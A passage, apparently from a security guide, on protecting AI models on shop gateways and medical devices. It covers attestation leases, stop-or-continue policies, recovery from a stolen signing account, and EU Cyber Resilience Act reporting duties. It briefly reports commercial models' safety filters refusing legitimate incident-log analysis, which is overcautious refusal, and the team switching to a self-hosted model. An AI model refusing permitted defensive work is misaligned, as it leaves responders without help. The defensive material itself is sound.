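The lease will not expire during an outage of up to two days, because the gateway always has at least 48 hours left when a renewal is due. If the key service stops renewing the lease as soon as the publisher withdraws the model, the exposure window for shop 12 is at most 48 + 2 + 72 = 122 hours, however long the shop is offline. A gateway that is still online can learn of the withdrawal sooner from the daily list.

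Renewing the lease also detects changes made on site. If a technician installs a different driver, the new measurements don't match the approved state, and the lease expires unless somebody approves the change. The publisher should bind the gateway's other credentials to the same approved state, so an intruder can't use them from another machine.

The lease depends on the protected hardware to count the hours and delete the key, so an intruder who has broken into that hardware can copy the weights and ignore the deadline. The lease can also be a nuisance for a small shop with poor internet, because the model may stop working even though nothing is wrong with it.

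### Stopping or running on old trust

A device that can't renew its lease must either stop or keep running on trust that may be out of date. An attacker who cuts the gateway's connection can exploit either rule, keeping a revoked model running if the gateway continues or switching off the theft detection if it stops.

The owner can compare the likely harm. Let p be the probability that the device is bad, B the harm if a bad device keeps running, and L the harm if a sound device stops. Stopping is better when

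p × B > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (L + B)

If stopping the shop's gateway would cost €50 in missed thefts, and a bad gateway could cause €5,000 of damage by leaking customers' pictures, the chain should stop it once p, the probability that the gateway is bad, exceeds 50 / 5,050, or about 1%. Nobody knows p exactly, but it rises the longer the gateway goes without updates.

A heart monitor is a much harder case because, as Oesch and colleagues warn, interrupting one can be as harmful as an attack. If B and L are equal, the hospital should stop the monitor only when it is more likely than not to be bad, and a few missed renewals are poor evidence of that. Automatic responses to tampering carry the same danger, because an attacker who can trigger the alarm can shut the monitor down.

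The hospital doesn't have to choose between everything and nothing, though. Oesch and colleagues want the policy to define in advance what a disconnected device may keep doing. A hospital and the supermarket chain might write these rules:

| Time without contact | Shop gateway | Heart monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | Works normally | Works normally |
| 1 to 3 days | Flags thefts but installs no new models | Measures and sounds alarms but accepts no remote commands |
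| Over 3 days | Stops the model and deletes its key | Keeps measuring, sounds alarms by simple fixed limits, and shows staff a warning to check the patient or replace it |

The fixed limits in the last row, such as a heart rate below 40, would probably miss some dangerous rhythms that the model recognises and cause more false alarms, but they still protect the patient better than a blank screen. Oesch and colleagues list safe behaviour without attestation as an open research question. They want researchers to test such policies in realistic failures and attacks, as well as measuring how accurately they detect compromised devices.

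### Getting back to a known good state

When somebody steals an account that can sign software, Sigstore's guide recommends blocking the attacker first, then repairing the systems, and only then investigating in full. Applied to the vision model, the steps would be:

1. The chain removes the stolen account from its list of accepted signers. The publisher revokes the account's other credentials and takes the bad model off the hub, but keeps a copy offline as evidence.
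2. The publisher builds a clean model from sources it has checked and signs it with an account that the gateways still accept. The gateways replace the bad model with this one.
3. The publisher searches the transparency log for everything the stolen account signed. The account's owner can say which signings were genuine, which helps to date the theft. The digests of the others go on the deny list.
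4. Once the owner has secured the account, the chain can accept it again. A publisher that signs with a long-lived key also has to replace that key.

Rebuilding everything is the safest repair, but it can take a long time, and meanwhile any good model signed only by the stolen account will fail the check. Going back to an earlier model is quicker, but on gateways with rollback protection the publisher must first sign that model again under a new version number.

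The chain also has to identify which gateways ran the bad model. This is quick if it has kept each gateway's attestation results with the digests of the models the gateway loaded. Gateways that were offline have no recent results, so the chain should treat them as affected until they reconnect. It should then recheck the flags from the exposure window, since a shop may have accused an innocent customer because of one. Microsoft recommends recording which model acted on which data, in what environment and under which policy, and the chain would be able to find the flags from those records.

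If an intruder controlled a gateway's operating system, the chain has to do more than replace the model. It has to reinstall the software, have the gateway prove that it started the approved version, and only then issue new credentials, because an intruder who is still present can steal those too. Because intruders can steal what a device holds, Oesch and colleagues want every device to have its own credentials and limited authority, and no device to hold a key that can sign updates for the others.

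Hugging Face carried out a large recovery of this kind after the July break-in. It closed the two weaknesses that had let the attacker run code, rebuilt the compromised servers, and revoked and replaced the credentials the attacker had reached. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. AI agents analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, rather than the days Hugging Face would have expected. Safety filters on commercial models blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish the real attack commands in the log from an attack. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own servers instead, and advises other companies to have one ready before an incident.

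### Duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes parts of this process legal duties. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connect to another device or a network, which would include the shop's gateway. The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer rather than on a customer such as the supermarket chain.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. They concern vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and severe security incidents, including those that could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's network. If the gateway's manufacturer learns on Monday at 9:00 that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it has to meet these deadlines:

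| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | Tuesday, 9:00 (24 hours) |
| Fuller notification, with any measures users can take | Thursday, 9:00 (72 hours) |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the fuller notification |

The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report normally goes to ENISA and the responsible national security team at the same time, and that team forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the national team may delay forwarding the report for security reasons in exceptional cases.

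These deadlines apply to telling the authorities. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, explain what they can do, but the Act sets no fixed deadline for this. If the manufacturer doesn't inform users in time, the national team may do so itself. The 24 hours start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, so the law doesn't limit how long detection can take.

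Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers will then have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and generally provide security updates for free. Where suitable for the product, updates must install automatically by default, though users can postpone them or opt out. Manufacturers must deliver security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible, which would let the chain fix a vulnerability without accepting a new version of the vision model. They must also keep a machine-readable list of at least the product's main software components, and correct, withdraw or recall a product that doesn't meet the Act's security requirements.

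The reporting duties also cover gateways sold before December 2027, but the update duties apply to those gateways only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date. Many gateways already in shops will therefore depend on whatever support their makers promised.

The Act is less clear about free models. It has lighter rules for open-source software stewards, which are organisations that support free software meant for commercial use but don't sell it. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page, their reporting duties do not yet apply. Someone who uploads a compressed model to a hub as a hobby would probably not have to report anything, even if the supermarket chain runs that model in every shop.
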